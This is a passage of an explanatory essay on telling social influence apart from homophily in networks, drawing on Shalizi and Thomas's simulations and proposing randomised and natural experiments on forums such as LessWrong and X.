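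If Joan follows Karl but he doesn't follow her, his posts may predict hers better than hers predict his even when he has no influence on her. Shalizi and Thomas found this pattern in simulated networks of 400 people who had no influence on each other. Everyone named one friend, and people preferred to name those with a more typical value of the hidden trait. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the prediction was stronger in the direction that would suggest influence. Without bias, this would happen in about half. The same problem could arise on X if followed accounts differ systematically from their followers.

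Influence can also be mistaken for a difference in values. Another simulation used a network with two clusters of people with different traits. People started with random choices and then repeatedly copied random neighbours. After 3,000 updates, one choice was much more common in one of the clusters, although the trait had no effect on the choice. During a single run, the association reversed. AI safety and AI ethics researchers could likewise study different questions partly because each group copied its own members, and an analyst might wrongly attribute all of the difference to their values.

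Shalizi and Thomas suggest repeatedly splitting a network into random halves and checking whether one half's past predicts the other half's future. This avoids selecting pairs with a tie, but they expect it to have little statistical power, and news that reaches both halves could still make one appear to influence the other. They also describe a study that added a comparison person who was just as similar but couldn't have had any influence. For researchers on X, this could be someone they only started following later. If Joan's topics already matched Karl's six months before she followed him, that part of the match probably isn't due to his posts.

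Researchers have continued to work on this problem. Shalizi's reading list, *Homophily and Influence in Social Networks*, includes an article by VanderWeele, Ogburn and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2012) on when flawed analyses can still validly test whether there is any contagion. The list also includes a method by McFowland and Shalizi (2023) that estimates influence by inferring people's hidden positions from the network.

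### Experiments and outside shocks

A randomised experiment avoids both problems because random assignment doesn't depend on people's traits or the day's news. LessWrong could run one, much as King and colleagues did with news stories. It could pair new posts that have similar early scores, randomly choose one from each pair to put at the top of the site for a day, and count how many other people write about each post's question over the next three months.

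This would show how much prominence helps a post, but not whether it matters who wrote it. To test that, a well-known researcher and an obscure one could write several posts together and draw lots to decide who publishes each. If the posts under the well-known name led to many more discussions of their questions, the author's standing would be the most likely reason. Readers could not know about the arrangement until afterwards, and some forums would not accept that. People who saw one post might discuss it with people who saw another, a problem that Salganik and colleagues avoided by keeping their eight worlds separate.

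When an experiment isn't possible, an interruption unrelated to the debate may partly substitute for one. Suppose a prominent researcher stops posting for four months because of an illness. Other people's posts on the researcher's usual topics fall from 40 a month to 28, while posts on comparable topics fall from 50 to 45. If the first group had also fallen by 10%, it would have reached 36, so the absence may account for the other eight posts a month. Coxon's resignation wouldn't qualify, because he chose when to leave and what to say. Nor would the release of ChatGPT, because it affected everyone at once.

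If the discussion carried on as before, that would be evidence that the researcher wasn't leading it at the time. They might still have set its agenda years earlier, since people can keep working on a question long after the person who raised it has stopped talking about it.
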